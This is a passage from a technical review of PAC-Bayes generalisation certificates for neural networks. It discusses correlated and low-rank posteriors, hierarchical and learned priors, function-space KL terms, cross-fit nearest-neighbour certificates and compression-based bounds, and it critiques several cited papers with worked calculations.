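The total correlation appears in the identity because the prior treats the weights as independent. If the prior has the same correlations as the posterior, they add nothing to the KL term. For the pair of weights with correlation 0.9, a prior with that correlation and the same marginals as the posterior makes the KL term zero.

The learner must choose the prior's correlations without using the examples in the bound, and a wrong guess can make the KL term much larger. With variance 1 for both weights, a prior with a correlation of 0.9 and an independent posterior give a KL term of 3.4 nats. This is about four times the 0.83 nats for an independent prior and a posterior with a correlation of 0.9.

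Convolutional layers are the most successful example of a prior that guesses well which weights to couple. A 5 × 5 filter that slides over a 28 × 28 image produces 576 outputs, each from 25 inputs, so the layer has 14,400 connections but only 25 distinct weights. If the prior drew all 14,400 connections independently, a posterior with exact copies would have infinite total correlation. If the prior instead draws 25 weights and copies them, the KL term counts each weight once. At the 1.81 nats per weight of the earlier example, the total would be 45 nats instead of 26,000. With sharing, the KL term also counts a shift in a weight's mean only once, which coupling the posterior alone can't achieve. This probably helps convolutional networks get better data-free certificates on MNIST.

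Weight sharing works here because the designer knows before seeing any labels that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. A hierarchical prior also couples the weights in advance, but through an unknown common scale.

### Low-rank weight matrices

The newest version of the idea, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), builds each m × n weight matrix from common factors as W = ABᵀ, where A is m × r, B is n × r and the rank r is small. Every entry of A and B has an independent Gaussian posterior. A layer with 784 inputs, 600 units and rank 15 then has 20,760 random numbers instead of 470,400.

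The entries of W are not independent, because weights in the same row share entries of A and weights in the same column share entries of B. Weights that share neither a row nor a column are uncorrelated.

Toure and Stephens prove that the posterior over W is "singular", meaning it puts all its probability on matrices of rank r or less, a set with zero volume in the space of all matrices. An ordinary Gaussian prior over W gives that set probability zero, so the KL term would be infinite. They avoid this by putting the prior on A and B too. Each entry's prior mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, and the KL term over the factors is finite. Since W is a function of A and B, the KL divergence between the posterior and prior over W can't be larger than the one over the factors, so the bound is valid.

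Their PAC-Bayes theorem compares the complexity penalty of this posterior with that of a factorised one over the full matrix. The ratio of the penalties is

√( r(m + n) / (mn) )

which is 0.21 for the layer above. But the theorem doesn't compare the two KL terms. It limits each of them by the number of random entries times the largest KL of any single entry, and then assumes that this largest KL is the same in both networks.

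That assumption is doubtful because KL terms grow much more slowly than the number of weights. In the MNIST network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the average was only 0.01 nats per weight. The low-rank layer has about 23 times fewer entries, so its KL term is no smaller if its entries average 0.23 nats each. Halving an entry's standard deviation relative to the prior adds 0.32 nats on its own. The entries of A and B probably also need more precision than single weights, because each one affects a whole row or column of W.

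Toure and Stephens also calculated the bound for a trained LSTM, a network for sequences. It was non-vacuous only for ranks below about 11, and for the full-rank network it was vacuous in every configuration. Their LSTM forecasting experiment used ranks of 14 and 20, above that limit. The theorem also requires independent training examples, but the examples in that experiment weren't independent because they were overlapping 24-hour windows of Beijing air-quality data. The zero-centred prior is another weakness, given how much Pitas gained on MNIST by centring the prior on the initial weights.

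The experiments measured accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and the low-rank networks did fairly well. In a transformer-based sentiment classifier, the low-rank posterior reached 80.6% accuracy with 1.5 million trainable parameters, compared with 75.2% and 19.8 million for the factorised posterior. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 81.2%. This fits the earlier evidence that the KL term can make a large factorised network perform worse, and that using fewer random weights reduces the effect.

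On hospital records, the two posteriors ranked patients by risk of death equally well, but the low-rank one had a worse log-likelihood. The low-rank posterior was better at recognising inputs unlike the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 compared with 0.77 on the hospital records, and 0.71 compared with 0.49 on the air-quality data. None of these results is a certificate, and Toure and Stephens tuned the weight of the KL term separately.

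### Larger networks

The evidence that coupling tightens certificates comes only from MNIST networks with under a million weights. Huang and colleagues also trained a larger network, a version of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, but reported only its test error. Correlating the Gaussian noise lowered that error from 17.7% to 14.7%. With data augmentation, the correlated Gaussian had a higher error than the factorised posterior (11.4% compared with 10.7%), and only the flow had a lower one (9.9%).

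Few certificate researchers have adopted correlated posteriors. García-Pérez and colleagues still used a factorised prior and posterior in 2025, including for the CIFAR-10 networks that collapsed to their priors. The certificates in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) rely on low-rank matrices, but their KL term comes from the size of a compressed file, not from a correlated posterior.

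## Can a hierarchical prior make the KL term smaller?

A hierarchical prior draws some of its parameters, such as the spread of the weights in each layer, from another distribution. The learner can then fit those parameters to the data, and each one adds only a few nats to the KL term. This removes the part of the KL term that comes from a badly chosen scale, but not the part that comes from moving the means or from weights that need more precision than the others in their group. Certificates with a single learned scale have existed since 2001. Richer hierarchies have improved accuracy, but they don't seem to have made any valid certificate for a large network much tighter.

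### The chain rule and a grid of scales

Let λ stand for the prior's own parameters. A hierarchical prior first draws λ from P(λ) and then the weights from P(w|λ). If the posterior has the same two levels, the logarithm of the ratio between them splits into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

KL(Q(w, λ)||P(w, λ)) = KL(Q(λ)||P(λ)) + the average of KL(Q(w|λ)||P(w|λ)) over λ from Q

The predictions depend only on w, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to the pair (w, λ) just as it does to w alone, and the learner can use the KL divergence for the pair in the certificate.

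In the simplest case, λ is one scale for the whole network, and the prior gives equal probability to C possible values. If the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q(λ)||P(λ)) is ln C, the same amount a union bound adds. For 1,000 values this is 6.9 nats, or about 0.0001 after dividing by 60,000 examples.

Dziugaite and Roy used an infinite grid, following Langford and Caruana. The allowed prior variances are c·exp(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, where c is the largest variance and b sets how fine the grid is. The jth value gets a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ, and these shares add up to 1. Choosing the jth value therefore adds about 2 ln j + 0.5 nats. With b = 100, neighbouring variances differ by 1%, and a variance 400 times smaller than c, about 600 steps away, adds 13 nats. They treated the variance as continuous during training and rounded it to the grid only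 when they computed the certificate.

### What a fitted scale leaves behind

Take a group of d weights with the same prior variance λ. Let σᵢ² be the posterior variance of weight i, and Δᵢ the distance between its posterior and prior means. The group's KL term is

½ Σ [ ln(λ/σᵢ²) + (σᵢ² + Δᵢ²)/λ − 1 ]

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best variance:

λ* = (1/d) Σ (σᵢ² + Δᵢ²)

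So the best prior variance is the average of the squared shift plus the posterior variance. At this value the last two parts of the formula cancel across the group, and what remains is

½ Σ ln(λ*/σᵢ²)

Every weight that must be more precise than λ* still adds to the KL term. It is easier to see why if we split the remainder in two:

(d/2) ln(average σ² / geometric mean of σ²) + (d/2) ln(1 + average Δ² / average σ²)

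The left part is zero if all the weights in the group have the same spread, and grows as their spreads differ more. The right part depends on how far the means move relative to the posterior's noise.

The MNIST network with 838,000 weights shows the difference. If every weight needed half of the prior's spread and no mean moved, a fixed prior would give a KL term of 266,000 nats, and a fitted one would give zero plus a few nats for choosing the scale. But suppose that only half of the weights need the narrower spread. The fixed prior then gives 133,000 nats, and the best single scale lowers this only to 93,000. Moving the means also stays expensive. If the average squared shift is just 1% of the average noise variance, it adds about 4,200 nats, even with the best λ. (A real learner would leave the weights noisier instead of accepting a KL term of 93,000 nats, so some of the benefit of a better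 scale should appear as a lower training error.)

The grid has to be fine enough that rounding λ* to the nearest value adds little to the KL term. If λ differs from λ* by a small factor eˢ, the KL term rises by about d·s²/4 nats. For 838,000 weights and 1,000 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a range of a million to one, the increase is at most about 10 nats. Larger networks need a finer grid, but the number of values only has to grow as √d, so ln C grows very slowly.

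Learning one scale therefore loosens the bound very little, and most of the data-free certificates described earlier already do this. Learning many scales may not tighten the bound much more. Pitas's MNIST bounds improved by only 5 to 10% even when every weight had its own prior spread, chosen from the data with no penalty added for that choice.

Fitting the prior can also make training worse. Blundell and colleagues got poorer results when they trained the prior's parameters together with the posterior's. They suggested that the prior's few parameters adapt much faster than the posterior's many, so the prior first fits the poor initial weights and then keeps the network near them.

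### One scale per layer

If the two halves in the example above are separate layers, giving each layer its own scale reduces the 93,000 nats to about 14. Layers seem to need different amounts of precision. In *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) found that the first and last layers of trained image networks had smaller posterior variances than the middle ones. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, also had smaller variances than convolutional layers.

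Zhang and colleagues centre the prior on the random initial weights and give each layer its own variance. They train these variances together with the posterior, on the same data. Their bound allows losses with no upper limit, so they don't have to cap the cross-entropy and divide it by 11.5:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/(γn) + γK(λ)

Here the learner can tune γ between two fixed limits, which are 0.5 and 10 in their experiments. K(λ) measures how much the loss varies from example to example for networks drawn from the prior. It is smaller for narrow priors, which is the main advantage of their bound over earlier ones for unbounded losses.

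Because the scales come from the training data, the bound needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues cover the range of possible scales with a finite set of points, apply a union bound over them, and limit how much the bound can change between neighbouring points. For k layers the correction is k/(γ₁n) times one plus a logarithm, where γ₁ is the smallest allowed γ. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm. By a rough calculation, the correction for 20 layers, 11 million weights and 50,000 examples is about 0.05, or about 60 nats per layer, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.3 for guessing among ten classes. This is already small, though a logarithmic grid would need fewer nats.

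The table shows their test accuracy, without data augmentation, next to that of ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, one scale | CIFAR-10, scale per layer | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, one scale | CIFAR-100, scale per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 90.2% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 66.9% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| VGG19 | 90.2% | 89.2% | 90.5% | 64.5% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
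| ResNet18 | 89.9% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 64.0% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| ResNet34 | 90.0% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| Dense121 | 91.8% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 74.0% | 71.4% | 72.2% |

Using a separate scale for each layer beat using a single scale in nine of the ten comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. Both came close to ordinary training, which had a slight advantage because Zhang and colleagues had chosen its settings on the test set.

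They also report large gains over earlier PAC-Bayes training, but the hierarchical prior doesn't seem to be the main reason. On a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, their method reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for the quadratic, λ and classic losses. When they replaced only their bound with either of two older bounds for unbounded losses, keeping the layerwise prior, accuracy fell to about 78.5%. The counterpart of K(λ) is much larger in those older bounds, which forces γ down and gives the KL term more weight.

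Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't produce a certificate, and they don't report one. They make predictions with the posterior's mean weights, which the bound doesn't cover. Training also has a second stage that drops the bound, including the KL term, and only reduces the training loss of the noisy network. Without that stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about ten points lower. They also estimate K(λ) from ten sampled networks per setting without accounting for the error in the estimate.

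There is also a gap in the proof. K(λ) bounds the average over prior networks of an exponential for a single example, but the proof needs a bound on the average of that exponential's nth power. This can be far larger than the nth power of the average, because a few bad networks dominate it when n is 50,000. K(λ) as defined can therefore be too small for the inequality to hold. A certificate would depend on this proof, though the accuracy results don't.

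### A scale for each unit or each weight

Smaller groups spread the nats for choosing a scale over fewer weights. The MNIST network has 1,210 units after the input, so choosing one of 1,000 scales for each would add about 8,400 nats, as much as the KL term of the network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with a data-free prior. Separate scales could still be worthwhile because each unit in the first hidden layer has 785 incoming weights. If half of those units needed half the spread of the rest, separate scales would save about 88 nats per unit.

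Giving each weight its own scale can make the KL term larger than fitting a single scale. If half of the weights, in no predictable pattern, need half the spread, recording which scale each weight uses adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per weight, or 580,000 nats in total, compared with 93,000 nats for a single fitted scale.

But the certificate doesn't need to include those choices, because the predictor never uses λ once it has the weights. The learner can average λ out of the prior and compare only the distributions over weights. Applying the chain rule in the opposite order shows what this saves:

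KL(Q(w, λ)||P(w, λ)) = KL(Q(w)||P(w)) + the average of KL(Q(λ|w)||P(λ|w)) over w from Q

The last part is never negative, so the marginal KL term, which covers only the weights, is never larger than the joint one. The difference is the number of nats used to specify λ beyond what can already be inferred from the weights.

In the example, averaging out the scales turns the prior for each weight into an equal mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. The KL term falls from 0.69 to 0.093 nats per weight, or about 78,000 nats in total. That is the lowest value possible for a prior that draws every weight independently from the same distribution around its centre, yet it is only 17% better than a single fitted Gaussian.

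Scale mixtures help more when most weights can be zero. Carvalho, Polson and Scott's "horseshoe" prior (2009) gives each weight its own random scale, usually close to zero but occasionally very large. In a cruder version, the prior sets each weight to exactly zero with probability 99%. If 1% of the trained network's weights are nonzero, each zero weight adds 0.01 nats to the KL term and each nonzero weight adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6, before counting the nats for its value. For 838,000 weights this comes to 47,000 nats, so with 60,000 training examples the certified error is at least 54%, even if the network makes no training mistakes.

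Switching off whole units adds far fewer nats to the KL term. Choosing 10% of the network's 1,200 hidden units adds only about 390 nats. Soumya Ghosh and colleagues applied horseshoe priors to units in 2018, but to find smaller networks, not to compute certificates. These priors are centred at zero, so they lose the benefit of being centred at the random initial weights.

Toure and Stephens also used a scale mixture as the prior for their low-rank factors, but their theorem can't reflect any benefit from it, because the bound penalizes every entry as much as the largest one.

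### Latent variables that couple the weights

The weights stay independent after averaging over the scales if each has its own scale, but not if many weights share one. If one weight is unusually large, the shared scale is probably large too, so the other weights are more likely to be large. The prior is then no longer factorised, and the KL term for a posterior with matching dependence doesn't include the full total correlation described in the previous section.

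Theofanis Karaletsos and Thang Bui took this further in 2020. In their prior, every unit has a small vector of latent variables, and the weight between two units is a random function of both vectors. Units with similar vectors get similar weights. The MNIST network has about 2,000 units including the inputs, so with two latent variables per unit, about 4,000 numbers would describe the broad pattern of 838,000 weights. If trained weights followed such a pattern, the KL term could be much smaller than with independent weights. Karaletsos and Bui tested the prior on uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, extrapolation, and selecting examples to label. They didn't compute PAC-Bayes certificates, and nobody seems to have done so since. It's unclear how much of this structure gradient descent produces, since trained weights usually stay close to their random initial values, which have none.

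The KL term can also be hard to compute. With a separate mixture on each weight, the marginal KL term is a sum of one-dimensional integrals, which a computer can evaluate. With shared latent variables, the density P(w) of a weight matrix is an integral over all of them at once. The usual approach is to sample values of λ, average P(w|λ) over the samples and take the logarithm. On average this underestimates ln P(w) and so overestimates the KL term, which is the safe direction. But if the posterior also has latent variables, the same method underestimates ln Q(w), which pushes the KL estimate down. A strict certificate must either include a confidence limit on the sampling error or use the joint KL term, which has an exact formula for Gaussians but is larger.

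The invalid certificates that Vashishtha published in October 2026 also use a hierarchy, with a random data distribution at the top level. They are invalid because they rely on a comparison over cells that understates the KL term. The theorem allows any division into cells, including a single cell that contains everything. In that case the penalty is zero whatever the network has learned, so the theorem would certify almost any training error as the true error.

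### Priors learned from other tasks

If a learner has several related tasks, it can learn the whole prior from them, including the mean and spread of every weight. This is PAC-Bayes meta-learning. In 2018 Ron Amit and Ron Meir extended the theorem to this case, with a "hyperprior" over priors and a "hyperposterior" that the learner fits to the tasks. The bound on the error for a future task has one penalty within each task, which adds up the two levels as in the chain rule, and another for the limited number of tasks T:

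√( (KL(hyperposterior||hyperprior) + ln(2T/δ)) / (2(T − 1)) )

With five tasks and δ = 0.05, this term is at least 0.81, even if the hyperposterior equals the hyperprior. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 500 tasks. Amit and Meir's experiments used variants of MNIST with shuffled labels or pixels, and the learned prior lowered the test error on new variants. But a bound of this type can give only a weak guarantee for future tasks when there are few tasks to learn from.

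For a single new task, a simpler option is to fix the learned prior and apply the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem to that task's data. The bound then needs no extra term for how the prior was learned, provided that none of the new task's examples were used to learn it. This is like training the prior on part of the data, except that the prior's data comes from other tasks, so the learner can use all n examples of the new task in the bound.

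In *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Schnaus, Lee and colleagues (2023) do this with a structured prior. They train a network on the first task and put a Gaussian around its weights, with a covariance that reflects how sharply the loss curves in each direction (a Laplace approximation). The covariance for each layer is a Kronecker product, which keeps the correlations between weights in that layer. This Gaussian becomes the prior for the next task, and they repeat the approximation to get the new posterior. The weights are therefore correlated in both the prior and the posterior, and the KL term still has an exact formula.

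The main technical difficulty is that the posterior has to combine the curvature from both tasks, and a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. Schnaus and colleagues use an iterative method to find the single product closest to the sum. In tests on small random matrices, the method's average error was about 1%, compared with 10% for the usual shortcut. They also tune three scaling factors per layer by minimising an approximate PAC-Bayes bound, which needs no further passes through the data.

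Schnaus and colleagues tested the certificates on LeNet-5, learning the prior on MNIST and the posterior on NotMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. The bound improved when they replaced a zero-centred prior with the learned one, again when they tuned the scaling factors, and again when they also trained the means on an approximate bound. Only the full combination gave a non-vacuous certificate, which bounded the error at 88.5% with 90% confidence, while random guessing has an error of 90%. Even this margin is doubtful, because they used 100 sampled networks for their predictions, and if they also used 100 to estimate the training error in the bound, the standard correction for sampling would probably raise the certificate above 90%.

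The learned prior improved accuracy more when data was scarce. On NotMNIST, it reached a similar accuracy to priors with the same spread for every weight, using about a tenth as many examples. Schnaus and colleagues also learned a prior for a 50-layer network from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. On a sequence of object-recognition tasks for robots, this prior reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, compared with 96.0% for a prior with the same centre but equal spreads, and 95.2% for one centred on zero. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. In tests on eight image data sets with up to 25 examples per class, the ImageNet prior was often more accurate than the alternatives, and its stated confidence often matched its error rate better.

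They report no certificates for the 50-layer network. CIFAR-100 with 25 examples per class gives 2,500 examples. Even with no training mistakes, guaranteeing an error below 50% from that many examples would require a KL term below about 1,700 nats for a network with about 25 million weights.

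## Does it help to measure complexity over functions instead of weights?

Measuring complexity over functions helps in theory, because many weight vectors compute the same function, and the KL term over weights includes differences between them that never affect a prediction. The KL term over functions is never larger, and a certificate may use it instead, but nobody can calculate it for an ordinary trained network. For ReLU networks, a computable compromise has roughly halved some loose bounds. A method from October 2026 drops the KL term altogether and gives much better certificates, though it is closer to a test set bound than to PAC-Bayes.

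### The data-processing inequality

Draw weights from Q and keep only the function that the network computes. This gives a distribution Q_f over functions, and the same step turns the prior P into P_f. The data-processing inequality is

KL(Q_f||P_f) ≤ KL(Q||P)

The proof in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) groups weight vectors by the function they compute. Within a group, the average of ln(P(w)/Q(w)) under Q is at most the logarithm of the average of P(w)/Q(w), because the logarithm is concave. That logarithm equals ln(P_f/Q_f), where f is the group's function. Averaging over all functions and changing the sign gives KL(Q_f‖P_f) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

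The PAC-Bayes theorem remains valid with the smaller KL term because Maurer's proof uses the weights only through the empirical risk and the risk, which are the same for all weight vectors that compute the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) therefore placed its prior over functions, and gave this as one reason its bounds were tighter than earlier ones.

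Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, give the exact size of the gap:

KL(Q||P) = KL(Q_f||P_f) + the average of KL(Q(w|f)||P(w|f)) over f from Q_f

This is the chain rule again. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses an equivalent identity from Lyle and colleagues (2020). The last part measures how differently the posterior and the prior spread their probability over the weight vectors that compute the same function. For example, it includes the nats that come from the posterior settling on one ordering of the hidden units.

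Honavar and colleagues also prove that no posterior over weights with the same distribution over functions can have a KL term smaller than KL(Q_f||P_f). The posterior that reaches this minimum divides probability among the weight vectors for each function in the same proportions as the prior. So a bound over functions is no tighter than the best bound over weights. It only removes the extra KL that comes from using a convenient posterior, such as a factorised Gaussian.

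The KL term over functions has a simple form for a Gaussian process, which very wide random networks approach. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) splits the term into two parts, one for the outputs on the training inputs and one for the outputs on all other inputs given the training outputs. If the posterior is the prior conditioned on fitting the training labels, the second part is zero and the KL term is ln(1/P_Y), where P_Y is the prior probability of fitting all the labels.

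Networks of ordinary width have no such formula. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) instead uses a proxy, the size of the network's outputs on a set of reference inputs. This may help to rank networks, but it can't certify one, because a certificate needs an upper limit on the KL term. Reducing a function to its outputs on a few inputs is another mapping, so it can lower the KL term but not raise it.

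### Rescaling ReLU networks

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) addresses one kind of redundancy, the rescaling of ReLU units described earlier. Its smallest example is a network with one hidden unit and two weights, which outputs w₂ · max(w₁x, 0).

Suppose two weights, w₁ and w₂, each have a standard Gaussian prior and a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Their KL term is then 1 nat. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the predictor unchanged but raises the KL term to 99 nats, and a factor of 100 raises it to about 10,000. Rescaling can therefore make the bound over weights arbitrarily loose.

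One remedy is a "lift", a description of the network that discards some of the redundancy but still determines the function. One such lift consists of the product of the weights along every path from an input to an output, together with the sign of every weight. Rescaling changes neither. The signs are necessary because the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same product, but the first network responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. The KL term over this description lies between the KL terms over functions and over weights.

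The KL divergence between distributions over path products is also impractical to compute. The product of Gaussian weights along a path isn't Gaussian, and its KL divergence rarely has a closed formula. Paths that share a weight have dependent products, so the total KL divergence isn't the sum of the divergences for each path. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units and 10 outputs has about 2.8 billion paths.

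Rouchouse and colleagues therefore use a weaker method, which gives every hidden unit one fixed rescaling factor and finds the factors that minimize the KL term over weights. Rescaling the posterior doesn't change the predictor, and the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so the learner can choose the factors after seeing the data without correcting the bound. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the KL term is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors, so only one choice is best. The algorithm updates one unit at a time by solving a quadratic equation and always converges to that choice.

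Measuring complexity over functions instead of weights typically reduced the KL term by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two. The experiments used fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 5.2 million weights and 86% accuracy. Some bounds dropped from above 100% to below it, which the paper counts as non-vacuous, although random guessing among ten classes gives 90% error. The posteriors were ordinary trained weights with the same amount of noise added to each, so no network was trained on the bound.

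Much of the gain from measuring complexity over functions probably comes from correcting a badly chosen prior scale. In the MNIST experiments the prior's standard deviation was 1 and the posterior's was 0.03, which adds about 3 nats per weight to the KL term before counting any shift in the means. A network with one hidden layer of 32 units, the size of the smallest one tested, has about 25,000 weights. Each hidden unit has 785 incoming weights and only 10 outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 lowers the unit's contribution to the KL term from about 2,400 nats to 640, again ignoring the means. A narrower prior for the first layer would do the same, and choosing one from a grid adds a few nats.

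Rouchouse and colleagues didn't compare their method with a prior that has a learned scale. They also didn't try a prior centred on the random initial weights, which their convergence proof doesn't cover. So it isn't clear that rescaling would improve the best data-free certificates.

### Certifying a network through its representation

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) certify an ordinary network with fixed weights, without a prior, a posterior or a KL term. They examine the network's representation, the vector that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer. They test the representation with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the most common label among the k training examples with the closest representations.

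The certificate for a network trained on all n labelled examples uses cross-fitting:

1. Split the examples at random into five folds. For each fold, train another network on the remaining four folds with the same recipe.
2. On the held-out fold, measure how often the nearest-neighbour classifier built from this fold network's representation gives the wrong label.
3. On the same examples, measure how often the nearest-neighbour classifier and the fold network disagree.
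4. On fresh inputs without labels, measure how often the fold network and the deployed network disagree.

If the deployed network makes a mistake, the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, or it disagrees with the fold network, or the fold network disagrees with the deployed one. The deployed network's error rate is therefore at most the sum of the true rates of these three events. Each rate is measured on examples that were not used to train the models involved, so inverting the binary kl gives an upper bound on it. The certificate is the smallest sum of these bounds over the five folds and seven values of k, with a union bound for the choice, and it holds with probability 95%.

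Göring and colleagues used the standard test images, without their labels, as the fresh inputs. The table gives their results for ReLU networks trained from scratch.

| Network | MNIST, test error | MNIST, certificate | CIFAR-10, test error | CIFAR-10, certificate | CIFAR-100, test error | CIFAR-100, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 19.4% | 44.6% |
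| ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 13.0% | 21.2% | 51.1% |
| Vision transformer | 0.9% | 3.5% | 12.3% | 31.9% | 37.1% | 99.3% |
| Fully connected | 1.5% | 4.9% | 44.6% | 95.5% | 75.2% | 100% |

The CIFAR certificates for the two ResNets are far better than any data-free PAC-Bayes certificate, and they cover the network that people would deploy. All of these networks were trained in the usual way, not on the bound. The method only evaluates the result, but it requires training five extra networks.

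On CIFAR, the certificates are two to three times the test error until they reach 100%, so a fully connected network with 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a vacuous certificate. The paper attributes 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 points of the ResNet-50's 12.4% to the three steps, but these total only 8.7, so the figures either leave out the confidence margins or contain a mistake. On MNIST, the paper calls the 2.6% certificate comparable to the tightest known and cites 2.3% for a fully connected network. Those figures match the 2019 result that others could not reproduce, and the convolutional network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a lower certificate of about 1.6%.

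The nearest-neighbour classifier isn't needed for the guarantee. The held-out fold is also new to the fold network, so one could count that network's mistakes directly. It can only be wrong where the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong or disagrees with it, so the direct count is never larger than the two counts combined, and the resulting bound is never looser. With labels for the 10,000 test images, counting the deployed network's mistakes would give about 4.7% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. The cross-fit certificate is mainly useful when every labelled example has gone into training and only unlabelled inputs are left. (Disagreement with a second model is also the basis of some certificates for much larger networks.)

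Göring and colleagues also use the nearest-neighbour classifier to diagnose why networks generalise. In one experiment, they trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that pushed the representations of same-class images apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from random guessing, and the nearest-neighbour error rose. They take this as evidence that well-grouped classes cause generalisation. The evidence is suggestive, but the nearest-neighbour error on new images is itself a test error, so we would expect it to rise as the network's test accuracy falls.

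In another experiment relevant to the KL term, researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on the noisy network's representation still reached 84%. The researchers suggest that the output layer is the fragile part, and that the precision it needs increases the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound. The comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, because it can use 40,000 labelled images to adapt to the noisy representation, while the output layer can't adapt.

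If a network learned its representation from other data, steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. The method then holds out a fifth of the new data and computes an ordinary test set bound from the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes on it. With DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, the certificates are 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on the thousand classes of ImageNet. These certificates apply only to the nearest-neighbour classifier, and only if the pretraining data did not include the evaluation images.

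### A prior over data distributions

Vashishtha's October 2026 preprint also tries to avoid measuring complexity over weights, by putting the prior on data distributions. Its headline MNIST certificates, 8.8% to 9.4%, are for the three convolutional networks, which have 110,578 to 4.2 million weights. These certificates don't follow from the paper's theory because, as explained earlier, the calculation uses a divergence over cells that can be smaller than the KL term over weights. The appendix doesn't fix this.

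The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard way to draw a random probability distribution, with base distribution F₀ and concentration α. For any division of the space of examples into finitely many cells, the random probabilities of the cells follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αF₀(cell). After n examples, the posterior is another Dirichlet process, whose base is a weighted average of F₀ and the data. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) describes α as the number of observations the prior is worth. Vashishtha uses α = 10 and n = 60,000, so the data get nearly all the weight.

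The appendix proves that the KL over weights is at most the full divergence over data distributions, and it derives the formula for the KL over cells. But it does not prove the theorem that replaces the full divergence with the KL over cells. The paper's own discussion of limitations describes the full divergence as the supremum over all ways of dividing the space, so the KL over any one division is only a lower bound on it.

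The paper states that the full divergence is finite, but it is infinite for the continuous base distribution in the theory, for the reason given earlier. The appendix's procedure for sampling from the prior and the posterior confirms this.

Digital images take only finitely many values, so F₀ could be uniform over all possible 784-pixel images with 256 grey levels. The divergence is then finite, but the paper's formula, with one cell per image, gives about 260 million nats, or more than 4,000 per training example.

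The reported penalty depends on the choice of cells, which is arbitrary because the theorem allows all three of these partitions. With the paper's 256 cells, every certificate on MNIST is the training error plus 8.70 points, which corresponds to about 900 nats. With the single cell mentioned earlier, the penalty is 0.9 points. With a million equal cells and each training image in its own cell, the penalty is about 600,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous.

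The appendix also has a version for smooth losses, which adds an allowance for cell size and treats the loss as constant within each cell. But the trained weights depend on where the examples lie inside the cells, so the KL over cells still doesn't limit the KL over weights.

The certificate would be valid if training used only the probabilities of the cells, because the weights would then be a function of those probabilities and the data-processing inequality would apply in the right direction. In the MNIST experiments, though, the cells divide only the images and ignore the labels. A learner restricted to them would be given the number of images in each cell but no information about which digits they show, so it could do no better than guess.

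## How are networks with millions or billions of weights certified?

Most certificates for networks of this size come from compression. The learner searches only among networks that a short file can describe, so the KL term is roughly the length of the file. The shortest files so far, at about 80 bits, describe small changes to large pretrained language models. The guarantee usually covers a compressed copy of the network, though a method from 2026 extends it to the original.

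### From file size to KL term

If a posterior puts all its probability on one network h, the KL term equals ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of h. The term is finite only if P(h) is positive.

A file format supplies such a prior. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a decoder, a program that turns files into networks. A network whose file has l bits gets the prior probability 2^(−l), so

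KL(Q||P) = l · ln 2

Kraft's inequality guarantees that the probabilities of all possible files add up to at most 1, as long as no file is the beginning of another. A short header giving the file's length meets this condition.

Suppose a network's file has 1,000 bits and the header adds 16. The KL term is then 1,016 × 0.693 ≈ 704 nats. With 60,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 2%, the certificate is 5.0%. Storing the 838,000 weights of the MNIST network from earlier sections at 32 bits each would take about 27 million bits, or 310 nats per training example. That is more than a hundred times the limit for a useful ten-class certificate.

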